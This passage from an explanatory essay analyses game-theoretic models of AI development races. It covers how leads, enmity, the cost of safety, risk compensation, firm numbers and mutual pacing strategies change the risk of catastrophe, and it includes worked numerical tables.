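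Finally, both developers have to know the size of the lead. A leader that overestimates its lead can fail badly to deter the laggard. Suppose the enmity is 0.9 and the leader thinks it is 0.1 ahead, so it drops to a safety level of 0.11. If it is only 0.08 ahead, and the laggard knows this, the laggard overtakes it with a safety level of about 0.03. The risk is then 97%.

A leader that is aware of its uncertainty may do better. Suppose it thinks its lead is equally likely to be 0.08 or 0.12, while the laggard knows which is true. To be sure of deterring the laggard, the leader would have to cut its level of care to 0.089, which is also what that option is worth. Full care is worth 0.090, so the leader slightly prefers to take full care and let the laggard pass, and the average risk is 10% instead of 89%. Slightly different numbers would reverse the choice. Still, the result fits Armstrong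 and colleagues' finding that the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own.

A laggard that commits first to full care doesn't need to know the size of the gap, because the leader can match that care and win with any lead. If the supposed laggard was actually ahead by 0.05, its rival will usually pass it, but with a safety level of about 0.95, so the risk is only 5%.

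## How do the cost of safety and the distance behind change the temptation?

So far, each unit of safety has reduced a developer's capability by one unit. A laggard 0.1 behind can therefore pass a fully careful leader by giving up just over 0.1 of its own safety. If each unit of safety reduced capability by less, the same cut would gain the laggard less capability, so it would have to cut more to pass the leader.

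Bova and colleagues measure capability on a longer scale, so that a firm gives up a smaller proportion of its score to reach a given safety level. We can get a similar effect by varying k, the amount of capability a firm gives up to be fully safe. To pass the leader, the laggard must then be less careful by Δ/k, and its gain from overtaking becomes e·s − Δ/k. Halving k therefore has the same effect on this gain as doubling the lead, Δ.

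The table shows what happens to a fully careful leader with a lead of 0.1 when enmity is 0.5.

| Capability that full safety costs | Safety level at which the laggard can pass | Gain from overtaking | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |

As the cost of safety falls, the laggard gains less from overtaking but does more damage if it does so anyway. Once full safety costs 0.2 or less, the laggard gives up, and the leader can be as careful as it likes.

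In this game, the closer a laggard is to the leader, the more it is tempted to cut safety corners. In Stafford and colleagues' model, where developers can wait for a technology to become safer, a laggard that draws level may instead become more careful.

### A race in which waiting makes the technology safer

In a preliminary draft from November 2022, Stafford and colleagues have in mind rival states that want to use AI for military or political advantage. As an older example of the tradeoff between safety and performance, they cite President Eisenhower's decision to let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons on their own authority if the Soviet Union invaded. This made it more likely that the commanders could stop an invasion, but also that one of them would start a nuclear war by mistake.

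Two states compete to be the first to use a new technology successfully. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which the other can see. In every period, both decide at the same time whether to deploy the technology or wait. A state at level 2 can deploy the strongest version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 1 can only build the weaker version, which it doesn't yet understand well. At the end of each period, each state has some chance of moving up a level. A state that reaches level 3 can use the technology with no risk of failure or disaster, so it wins unless its rival gets there at the same time.

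Before that, an attempt to use the technology can win the race, cause a disaster or achieve nothing. The chance of achieving nothing is σ1 for the weaker version and a lower σ2 for the stronger one. The chance of a disaster depends on how well the state understands what it is deploying. It is δ0 if the state works at the limit of its knowledge and a lower δ1 if it holds back by one level. If both states make an attempt, the one with the stronger version goes first. If the versions are equally strong, a coin toss decides the order.

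The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 in a disaster. These are Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs with 1 subtracted from each, so e is still the enmity.

Each state in this model sees how much its rival knows, but not what its rival is about to do. Stafford and colleagues also consider only strategies that depend on current knowledge levels, so neither state can reward the other for having held back earlier.

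### A laggard that is close enough to gamble

Suppose an attempt at the limit of a state's knowledge has an 11% risk of disaster, and holding back by one level reduces the risk to 1%. Stafford and colleagues use these values in one of their diagrams. Suppose also that an attempt with the weaker version achieves nothing 86% of the time, which is within the range they consider. A technology of the same power then gives very different results depending on which state attempts it.

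| Who deploys the weaker version | Wins | Causes a disaster | Achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state at level 1 | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| A state at level 2 | 13% | 1% | 86% |

At level 1, the laggard's gamble is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. But if the laggard does nothing, it will probably lose, and with an enmity of 0.9, losing is nearly as bad as a disaster.

We solved the model with these numbers, the diagram's 75% for σ2 and its 1% chance per period that a state moves up a level. In the table, e(1 − σ1) is the enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt with the weaker version ends the race, whether in victory or disaster.

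| Enmity | e(1 − σ1) | What the laggard does | Total risk with one state behind | Total risk with both at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | Waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.126 | Gambles | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard makes an attempt in every period, and the race ends in disaster 41% of the time. If the laggard catches up, it still uses the weaker version but understands it better, and the total risk falls to about 7%.

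The three rows illustrate three different cases. Stafford and colleagues prove that all three must arise if δ1 is low enough, δ0 is intermediate, and progress is either slow enough or fast enough.

- If e(1 − σ1) is at most 2δ1, both states wait until one of them has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.
- If e(1 − σ1) is above 2δ1 but no higher than a threshold τ, the laggard waits, and the race is more dangerous when the two states are level.
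- If e(1 − σ1) is above τ, the laggard gambles, and the race is more dangerous when one state is behind.

The 2δ1 comes from the choice facing two states that are level. If both wait, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is e/2. An attempt with the weaker version ends the race with probability 1 − σ1, which spares the state that expected loss, but it carries a risk δ1 of disaster. The attempt is worthwhile if (1 − σ1)e/2 > δ1, or equivalently if e(1 − σ1) > 2δ1.

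The proof gives a range for τ, from 2δ1 to 1 − σ2 − δ0 + δ1, but no formula. With the numbers above, τ lies between 0.02 and 0.15.

The model has only three knowledge levels, so it has no simple measure of distance. A laggard is far behind if the technology it can build now is unlikely to work, meaning that 1 − σ1 is small. Such a laggard gives up even if it hates losing. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who has dropped so far back that cheating wouldn't help. A runner who is neck and neck with a rival can hope to win honestly. The runner most likely to take a short cut is slightly behind and desperate to win.

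In Armstrong's game, by contrast, a laggard that has caught up can win with a tiny cut in safety, so it is very tempted to make one. The results differ because in Stafford and colleagues' model, knowledge makes a technology of a given power safer, and a state that has caught up has a good chance of winning without taking a large risk. Which model fits AI better depends largely on whether a lab that catches up in capability also catches up in understanding how to make its systems safe. A lab that copied a rival's methods without doing the underlying research might not gain that understanding.

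The results hold up fairly well when Stafford and colleagues include more than two states, or assume that even the highest knowledge level carries some risk. They find that greater enmity never makes the race safer, so reducing it is always a good idea. Helping a laggard catch up is less reliable, because a laggard that was too far behind to cut corners on safety may start doing so as the gap narrows.

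### Would it help if the leader waited?

A leader that fears a reckless laggard may take more risk itself, because winning would end the race before the laggard could cause a disaster. Stafford and colleagues find that in some cases the leader deploys its strongest version, which also ensures it goes first. When they change the model so that an accident harms only the state responsible, the leader no longer has this reason to hurry.

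In the example with an enmity of 0.9, the leader makes attempts with the weaker version, each with a 1% risk of disaster. Given what the laggard is doing, these attempts make the race safer. If the leader waited while the laggard kept gambling, the total risk would rise from 41% to 70%.

But in the same example, the laggard would stop gambling if the leader could bind itself to wait until it had mastered the technology or the laggard had drawn level. The total risk would then fall to about 3%. This is our own calculation, since Stafford and colleagues don't consider this case. With the leader waiting, the laggard has a roughly even chance of drawing level before the leader reaches level 3. That gives the laggard something to lose, so an 11% risk of disaster is no longer worth taking.

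The leader would benefit too, with its expected payoff rising from −0.51 to −0.24. But it would find the promise hard to keep, because once the laggard was waiting, the leader could do even better by making a few low-risk attempts. If the laggard expected this, it would start gambling again.

The result is also sensitive to how dangerous the laggard's technology is. When the laggard's attempts have an 11% risk of disaster, the leader's restraint prevents most disasters. If that risk were 9%, the laggard would gamble even if the leader was certain to wait, and the total risk would be 58%, compared with 34% if the leader made no promise.

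### When safety research makes the race more dangerous

In that last example, safer technology encouraged the laggard to gamble. This is *risk compensation*, the tendency to take more risks when each one becomes less dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that it can be strong enough for safety research to raise the total risk of disaster.

They illustrate this with an enmity of 0.3 and a weaker version of the technology that carries a 5% risk once a state understands it well. The states' behaviour changes when the risk of deploying the most powerful technology they can build passes about 17%, and again when it passes about 20%. We used their settings to calculate the total risk in a race that starts with one state behind.

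| Risk of each attempt at the limit of a state's knowledge | While one state is behind | If the laggard draws level | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait | Both deploy the weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits | Both deploy the strongest version | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy the strongest they can build | Both deploy the strongest version | 17% |
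| 6% | Both deploy the strongest they can build | Both deploy the strongest version | 6% |

Research that reduced the risk of each attempt from 22% to 16% would make a disaster about four times as likely. Even cutting the risk to 6% would leave the race more dangerous than it was at 22%, because neither state would hold back any longer.

When the risk falls from 22% to 18%, the leader stops waiting, although the weaker version it deploys is no safer than before. Stafford and colleagues attribute this to what the leader expects to happen if the laggard catches up. At 22%, it expects both states to be careful, so it is willing to wait. At 18%, it expects both to deploy the strongest version, so it would rather win before the laggard catches up.

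When enmity is higher, states are willing to deploy more dangerous technology anyway, so further safety research is more likely to help. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing a partial safety advance with rivals until it is large enough to reduce the total risk. They also suggest making a less powerful system safer, so that states will choose it over a more dangerous one. The danger for a careful AI developer is that sharing its safety techniques lets rivals take risks with less expected harm to themselves.

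In Gan's model, risk compensation cancels only part of the benefit of safety research. Three racing labs each start by devoting half their computing power to capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept that share the same, the probability would fall to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%. For productivity improvements of 25%, 50% and 100%, this response cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

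One reason for the difference may be that Gan's labs can adjust their speed gradually, while Stafford and colleagues' states have only two or three options. With so few options, a small improvement in safety can move a state straight from waiting to a dangerous deployment. Actual labs face both kinds of choice, since they can shift computing power a little at a time but must either release a model or hold it back.

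### One reckless rival, or many

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that the danger comes from whichever player restricts its technology least, whereas the models so far have assumed that it comes mainly from whoever is first or whoever deploys. Looser restrictions make a technology more powerful, but loosening them past some unknown point causes a catastrophe for everyone. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and more powerful technology improves a player's odds of winning it.

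In any equilibrium in which players don't choose at random, they all choose the same restrictions, even if some care much more about winning than others. The danger depends only on the least careful player, so any more careful player will always want to relax its restrictions a little, which improves its chance of winning without adding danger. The player that values winning most determines how careful the whole group can be.

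Polborn shows that it is always an equilibrium for every player to drop its restrictions completely, because one player's caution can't make the world safer if the others are reckless.

There may also be safer equilibria, but even in these, players can take large risks for a prize much smaller than their possible loss. In Polborn's numerical example, winning is worth 0.1, and each player loses 1 in a catastrophe. If a player whose technology is twice as powerful as its rival's is eight times as likely to win (an exponent of 3 in the formula for winning), the safest equilibrium for two players has a 6.7% probability of catastrophe. With an exponent of 30, which makes power much more decisive, the probability is 42%.

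The players choose at the same time, so we have to change the game to see how a rival would respond to visible caution. In the example with the 6.7% risk, if one firm publicly binds itself to restrictions that leave a 3% risk, its rival's best response is to run a risk of about 4.6%. If the first firm limits itself to 0.5%, the rival chooses about 1.3%.

In both cases, the rival overtakes the careful firm, but the world is safer than in the ordinary equilibrium. The careful firm's expected payoff is −0.020 in that equilibrium, −0.025 if it limits itself to 3%, and −0.008 if it limits itself to 0.5%. With the 3% limit, it loses much of its chance of winning and still faces considerable risk. The 0.5% limit lets the rival win almost safely, which is better for the careful firm than a dangerous race.

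Polborn suggests in a footnote that players who chose in turn would end up at the safest equilibrium of the original game. In this example, though, the first player does better by being much more careful than at that equilibrium.

Polborn also finds that the risk of catastrophe is highest with two competitors, provided that no player values winning more than it fears a catastrophe. When power gives the smaller advantage, the risk in the safest equilibrium falls from 6.7% with two players to 2.6% with ten. With more rivals, slightly loosening its restrictions is less likely to make a player win, but the player would still lose everything in a catastrophe.

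*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect to be worse off if anyone succeeds. Dziuda explained in a summary by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

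The two models give different results partly because they treat safety differently. In Polborn's earlier paper, restrictions only reduce power, and all the danger comes from one careless player. In the later one, safety uses up resources, and a firm with many rivals has more reason to use them for speed instead. Large AI labs do devote chips and staff to safety, which favours the later model. But a single lab's system might be enough to cause a disaster, as in the earlier model.

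They also have different implications for a visibly careful firm. UChicago Harris reports that in the later model, if one company convincingly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A cautious government project could have a similar effect on private firms.

Gan also finds that rivals slow down if one lab holds back a great deal, but far too little to make the race safe. When one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, but it would have fallen to 6% if all three labs had followed the same restriction.

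### How much speed does safety actually cost?

All these predictions depend on safety work slowing a developer down, which researchers often assume. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes that a country can always speed up by moving resources away from reducing risk. Gan likewise assumes that labs start with 5% of their computing power in safety research, and doesn't estimate the figure from any lab's accounts.

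The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind those that put speed first. For example, a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. But its researchers could be working on the next model during the tests, so a rival can't conclude from a late release alone that the firm's research has slowed.

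Some safety work also makes a product better. Preventing an AI from making costly mistakes, for example, makes it safer and makes customers more willing to pay for it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety investments are therefore hard to separate from quality improvements, and that strong competition should encourage companies to prevent many kinds of accident. The argument is weaker for catastrophic risks, which customers may never notice. The paper cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities as evidence that companies neglect these risks.

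The cost of safety is hard to measure. A lab's total safety budget would overstate it, since some of the money would have gone into making the product reliable anyway. The length of a release delay would also overstate it if research continued during the delay. A good measurement would compare how quickly similar labs advanced with different amounts of safety work, but there are few leading labs, and they differ in many other ways.

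Suppose a lab raises its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power by cutting capability research from 50% to 30%. Under Gan's assumptions, the development that takes 18 months in the scenario described earlier would then take about 21. If the lab took the computing power from serving customers instead, there would be no delay.

The delay is short because Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of research, and that the lab's stock of chips doubles every six months. If the pace were proportional to computing power, the delay would be about four months.

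For the same reasons, a pause can delay a lab by less time than the pause lasts. A lab that stopped capability research for the first 12 months but kept buying chips at the usual rate would finish only about 5 months late, because it would resume with four times as much computing power. This assumes that investors and customers would keep paying for the chips during the pause, which they might not.

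| What the lab does | Delay | Its chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the usual shares | None | 33% |
| Takes computing power for safety from serving customers | None | 33% |
| Takes it from capability research | 3 months | 29% |
| Pauses capability research for the first 12 months | 5 months | 25% |

The last column uses Gan's formula for how a head start affects the odds, with two rivals that don't change their own speed. A lab that devotes five times as much computing power to safety can look far more careful than its rivals yet be only slightly less likely to win. If a lab that was behind took this caution to mean the careful lab was slow, it would overestimate how much cutting corners could help it catch up.

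## Can a leader slow down in full view without losing the race?

In a race with no finishing line, a leader that slows down gives up its lead but need not lose, provided its rival slows down too after drawing level. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when slowing down is in both firms' interests, even if they care only about profit. They wrote the paper in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development. Unlike the developers in Armstrong's and Polborn's games, a firm in this paper can slow down, watch how its rival responds and speed up again.

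### Two firms and a safety threshold

At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). The *safety threshold* is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a constant rate g, which is less than 1. The hazard rate is zero until the more capable firm passes the threshold, and then depends on how far above it the firm is. During a pause, the danger continues until safety work catches up with the AI that already exists.

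A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. If its capability is A and its rival's is B, it earns e^(αA − βB) per unit of time, where α is greater than β. It discounts future profits at rate r, and a disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about harm to everyone else.

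In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. The unit of time is arbitrary and is treated here as ten years. A firm at full speed adds about 20% a year to its own profits and takes about 10% a year from its rival's. Firms discount future profits by about 30% a year, and safety advances half as fast as a firm can. The hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. If both firms raced from the threshold, the chance of a disaster would be 6% within two years, 33% within five and 80% within ten.

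### Why catching up need not start a race

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. One is to race at full speed whatever happens. The other, the *pacing strategy*, depends on where a firm stands:

- A laggard races until it draws level.
- A leader on the threshold moves along it at speed g while the laggard catches up. A leader above the threshold pauses, though it may race a little further first.
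- Firms that are level advance to the threshold and then move along it together. If they are slightly above it, both pause until safety work catches up.

These rules apply when the leader is neither too far ahead of its rival nor too far above the threshold. The plan then includes a sprint by the rival, so the leader has no reason to treat it as an attack. The sprint also adds no danger, because the hazard depends only on the front-runner.

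Once the laggard has caught up, it could keep racing. But the former leader would then be behind, and under the same strategy it would race to catch up. If the former leader sees the move immediately, the overtaking firm never opens a gap, so it faces the danger of a race without earning a leader's profits. In the example, pacing together from the threshold is worth 0.4 to each firm, or four years of its current profits in our ten-year unit, while racing on is worth only 0.3448. Fudenberg and Koh also show that hidden internal models make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts.

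Restraint can also come too late. In the example, two firms that are level with each other would rather race than wait once they are about 0.65 above the threshold, or 6.5 years of progress at full speed. Safety work would need about 13 years to catch up. Even if both firms paused, the chance of a disaster in that time would be over 90%, so they have little future to protect and take what profits they can.

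### How dangerous does a race have to be?

Whether each strategy is an equilibrium depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard rate that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual, changing hazard. In the example it is 0.9, or 9% a year.

Fudenberg and Koh's first theorem compares the effective hazard with two cutoffs. It covers strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold, not on the firms' past behavior.

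| Effective hazard | In the example | Which of the two strategies is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% a year | Always racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 5% to 10% a year | Both |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 10% a year | Pacing |

The cutoffs measure what a firm loses by slowing down. A firm that paces gives up a fraction 1 − g of its speed. If it paces alone, its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α. If both firms pace, each firm's profit growth falls by only (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slower progress does it less harm.

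Below the lower cutoff, the firms gain more from the growth that racing brings than they lose from its danger, so even a guaranteed mutual slowdown would leave them worse off. Above the upper cutoff, a race is so dangerous that a leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that never will. Between the two cutoffs, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Both would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can make the other slow down just by doing so itself.

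*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is bleaker and argues that universal acceleration is the only equilibrium. It argues in part that companies and states see the loss of markets or sovereignty as certain and immediate, but a catastrophe as merely probable and distant. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm falls behind gradually and can start catching up whenever it likes, so universal acceleration is one of two possible outcomes over the middle range of danger. The bleaker view fits better if a lab that loses its lead can never recover.

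The two cutoffs differ by (1 − g)β, where β is the harm a rival's progress does. If β were 1.8 in the example instead of 1, the lower cutoff would fall from 5% to 1% a year, while the upper one would stay at 10%. When each firm's progress mostly cancels out the other's, they gain little by racing together, so a smaller danger is enough to make joint restraint worthwhile. Greater enmity never makes the race safer in Stafford and colleagues' model. Here it can, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because always racing remains an equilibrium up to the same upper cutoff.

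### What a slowdown is worth to the leader

Suppose the leader is at the threshold and 0.1 ahead, which is a year of progress at full speed. If it slows to the pace of safety work, a racing laggard catches up after two years. Those two years carry no danger, and the leader's profits stay constant because its own progress and its rival's offset each other.

| What happens | Leader's payoff | In years of its current profits |
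|---|---|---|
| Both race from the start | 0.3448 | 3.45 |
| The leader slows, then both race once level | 0.3396 | 3.40 |
| The leader slows, then both pace once level | 0.370 | 3.70 |

Fudenberg and Koh report the first two payoffs, and the third follows from their formulas. If the rival never slows, the leader gives up its lead for two safe years and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced. If the rival paces itself once it catches up, the leader is about 7% better off. Slowing is therefore the better choice if the leader thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to pace itself.

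Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly agree that the industry may soon need to slow down, but that no lab can risk doing so alone. In this example, a leader could risk slowing down first even on fairly weak evidence that its rival would follow.

The laggard gains much more than the leader. If both pace once they are level, the laggard's payoff is about 0.469 per unit of its own current profits, compared with 0.3448 if the leader races from the start. Most of that gain comes from catching up at no risk, and the laggard would keep much of it even if a race followed. The leader therefore has to rely on the laggard preferring 0.4 from pacing to 0.3448 from racing once the two are level, not on its gratitude.

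The leader also can't tell in advance whether its rival will slow down after catching up or never slow down. Both kinds of rival race at full speed for the first two years, and by the time they behave differently, the leader has lost its lead. If the leader took the rival's early speed as proof of bad faith and sped up again, it would ruin a slowdown that might have worked.

The required confidence rises quickly with the size of the lead. In every row below, racing from the start is worth 0.3448.

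| Lead | If both pace once level | If both race once level | Chance of pacing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3827 | 0.3418 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 0.3699 | 0.3396 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.3534 | 0.3368 | 48% |
| 0.3 | 0.3444 | 0.3352 | No chance is high enough |

With a lead of more than about 0.29, or nearly three years, the leader would rather race forever than slow down immediately, even if it were certain that the laggard would also slow to the pace of safety work once the two were level. A larger lead gives it more to give up and a longer wait for the benefits of mutual restraint. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, a larger lead lets the leader take more care and still win. Here, slowing to the pace of safety work means giving the lead away, so a leader that is barely ahead is the most willing to do it.

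### The threat of going back to a race

Firms can also base their choices on their rival's past behavior. Under a *grim trigger*, two firms that are level pace until either breaks the pattern, then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove in their third proposition that this strategy can keep both firms on the threshold permanently if and only if, at every stage, each would rather pace forever than race forever. With the profit formula above, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as before.

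To make the threat credible, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard rate never exceeds (1 − g)α, however far the front-runner gets above the threshold. If one firm holds back by one unit of capability during a race, the logarithm of its profits falls by α. The total hazard it avoids over time is at most the highest hazard rate divided by 1 − g, which is no more than α. The firm therefore does at least as well by continuing to race.

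The hazard in the worked example keeps rising, which breaks this assumption. But a constant hazard of 9% a year above the threshold satisfies it and gives the same payoffs in the tables above. Both firms would then keep to a pace worth 0.4, because breaking from it would lead to a race worth 0.3448.

Gan reaches the opposite conclusion about voluntary pledges. In Gan's model, labs would not keep a pledge to adopt a common slow pace, because each would gain by speeding up again. But the model assumes that each lab chooses one constant share of computing power for capability research, so its rivals cannot respond if it breaks the pledge. Actual labs can respond, though perhaps not quickly.

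A grim trigger is also unforgiving. If the chance of a false alarm were 5% a year, a permanent race would probably begin within 14 years, even if neither firm cheated. The pacing strategy handles mistakes better. If one firm edges ahead, the other draws level, and both then pause until safety work catches up.

Firms that cooperate to raise their profits won't necessarily choose the safest arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh find that when progress is very profitable, two firms can both do better if they take turns, with one racing while the other waits, than if they both pace. Taking turns moves them above the threshold, so they accept some danger in exchange for faster growth. This arrangement requires α to exceed the sum of the discount rate and the hazard rate, which it doesn't in the worked example.

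Patient firms have more reason to pace themselves when the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, because they give more weight to the later years of a race, when the front-runner is far above the threshold and a disaster is more likely. In the example, firms discount the future by 30% a year. If they discounted it by less than about 25%, always racing would no longer be an equilibrium. If the hazard were the same at every distance above the threshold, patience would not affect the cutoffs or the effective hazard.

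Faster safety progress favours pacing too. It does make racing less dangerous, and so more attractive, because the front-runner doesn't get as far above the threshold. But it also lets a firm that paces grow faster, which reduces the extra profit from racing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this second effect is at least as strong as the first. In the example, always racing stops being an equilibrium once safety advances at more than about 66% of a firm's full speed. But if the hazard rises slowly enough with distance above the threshold, always racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a firm can.

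They also prove that a lower hazard at every distance favours racing. Safety research therefore encourages restraint if it raises the threshold faster, but can encourage a race if it only makes being above the threshold less dangerous. The second case resembles Stafford and colleagues' risk compensation.

### More rivals, better safety work and a final prize

The theorem covers only two firms. With more, a leader that slows down has to hope that every rival that draws level will pace. If each of four rivals were 60% likely to pace, independently of the others, the chance that all four would pace would be 13%. That is below the 17% needed in the two-firm example, though the required figure would change with more firms.

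In Gan's model, where labs can't retaliate, more competitors also strengthen the incentive to race. Two labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most they can. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve the pressure to keep up. Between Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs, a binding rule would mean that firms don't have to guess whether the others will hold back.

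Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms have the same top speed, so a leader that slows for long enough always loses its lead to a rival at full speed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a follower whose own research is slower than the leader's at full speed, but who also learns from the leader's work. This follower can't overtake a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the paper's calibration, that research runs at about 13% of the leader's full-speed pace, and the leader can stay ahead with only about 0.9% of its computing power in capability research. The gap may still shrink as the follower learns from the leader, which would leave the leader less time to respond if it stops altogether.

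In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the safety threshold rises at the same rate, g, whatever the firms do. In practice, a lab that slows its capability research could move chips and researchers into safety. Gan assumes that quadrupling the share of computing power for safety research makes safety knowledge grow 1.5 times as fast. If the threshold responded similarly, g would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and always racing would no longer be an equilibrium. But safety researchers may also need more capable models to study, in which case a long pause would slow their work too, and would achieve nothing if it stopped safety progress entirely.

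Both firms in the example also know where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross, but actual estimates of the danger vary widely. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, and a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed. These estimates measure different things, but the range is wide enough that two labs could easily disagree. In the example, a leader that believed the effective hazard was 9% a year might slow down and let a rival that believed it was 4% draw level. The rival would then keep going because it thought the race was worth the risk. The leader therefore has to judge both the danger and what its rival believes about it.

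The most important assumption may be that nobody ever wins the race outright. Profits depend on relative capability at every moment, so an overtaken firm can always fight back, and the threat of a future race always matters. If the first firm to reach some level of capability won everything instead, two equally capable firms that pace would each have an even chance of winning. If one could sprint to the finish before the other could respond, with a 10% risk of disaster, its chance of winning safely would rise to 90%. Its rival's threat to race afterwards would not deter it, because the race would already be over.

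In Gan's results, labs race harder when arriving early gives them a bigger advantage. Three racing labs devote 50% of their computing power to capability research in the baseline. They cut this to 8% if an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning half as strongly, and raise it to 95% if it improves them twice as strongly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when the winner gains a decisive advantage and later arrivals get little, firms may rush to build and deploy AI even if they expect a loss from doing so. Verifying one another's research slows this race during development but makes it less stable in the last stage, when one firm may be close enough to break away.

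## What else can a rival infer from caution?

The calculations so far mostly assume that a rival knows why a developer is being careful. In practice, the rival may see only that the developer has slowed down and have to guess why.

| What the rival concludes about the careful developer | How it is likely to respond |
|---|---|
| It is slow, so it is within reach | Temptation to overtake |
| It is so far ahead that it can afford to take care | Discouragement |
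| It has learned that the technology is dangerous | Restraint |
| It will hold back whatever others do | Temptation to overtake, since nobody will fight back |

### Slow, or comfortably ahead?

In the game devised by Armstrong and colleagues, a laggard benefits from overtaking when the enmity times the leader's safety level (e·s) is greater than the lead (Δ), so it needs to know the lead as well as the safety level. Suppose the enmity is 0.5 and the leader takes full care (s = 1) whether its lead is 0.1 or 0.6. The laggard gains 0.4 by overtaking if the lead is 0.1, but loses 0.1 if the lead is 0.6.

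A laggard that is unsure how far behind it is may still compete. Suppose the lead is either 0.1 or 0.6 and competing costs the laggard 0.05. The laggard can choose a safety level just under 0.9, which wins only if the lead is small. Competing is then worthwhile if the laggard thinks the chance of a small lead is above 1 in 8. If competing cost 0.2, the laggard would have to think that chance was above 1 in 2. A leader's caution therefore discourages a laggard only if competing is expensive or the laggard is fairly sure that it is far behind.

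A rival may be able to infer something about the size of the lead from the leader's caution. Armstrong and colleagues find that when each of two teams knows only its own capability, more capable teams take more care. With an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6, while one with a capability of 0.3 chooses 0.2. An observer could therefore infer from a high safety level that a team is strong. But if rivals started doing so, weaker teams would have a reason to copy the strong ones, which would make the inference less reliable.

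Rivals also find a firm's lead hard to judge if they observe its internal capabilities only after a deployment lag, as Fudenberg and Koh assume in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. A lab that has released nothing for six months may have paused, or may be holding back its best model.

### Is it safer if everyone knows who is ahead?

If capabilities were public, a laggard would know whether a careful leader was close enough to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues find that this knowledge can make the race more dangerous. They compare races in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

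Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. A higher μ makes differences in capability matter more and cuts in safety matter less. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| μ | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
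| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that knows nothing has an even chance of winning anyway. Half the time, cutting safety would only endanger a victory it would have had without the cut. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting safety.

When μ is high, it is more dangerous for all capabilities to be public than for teams to know only their own. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks when they are weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from teams that are close in capability, even if both are strong. As μ rises, two teams become less likely to be close, but the chance that both are weak falls faster.

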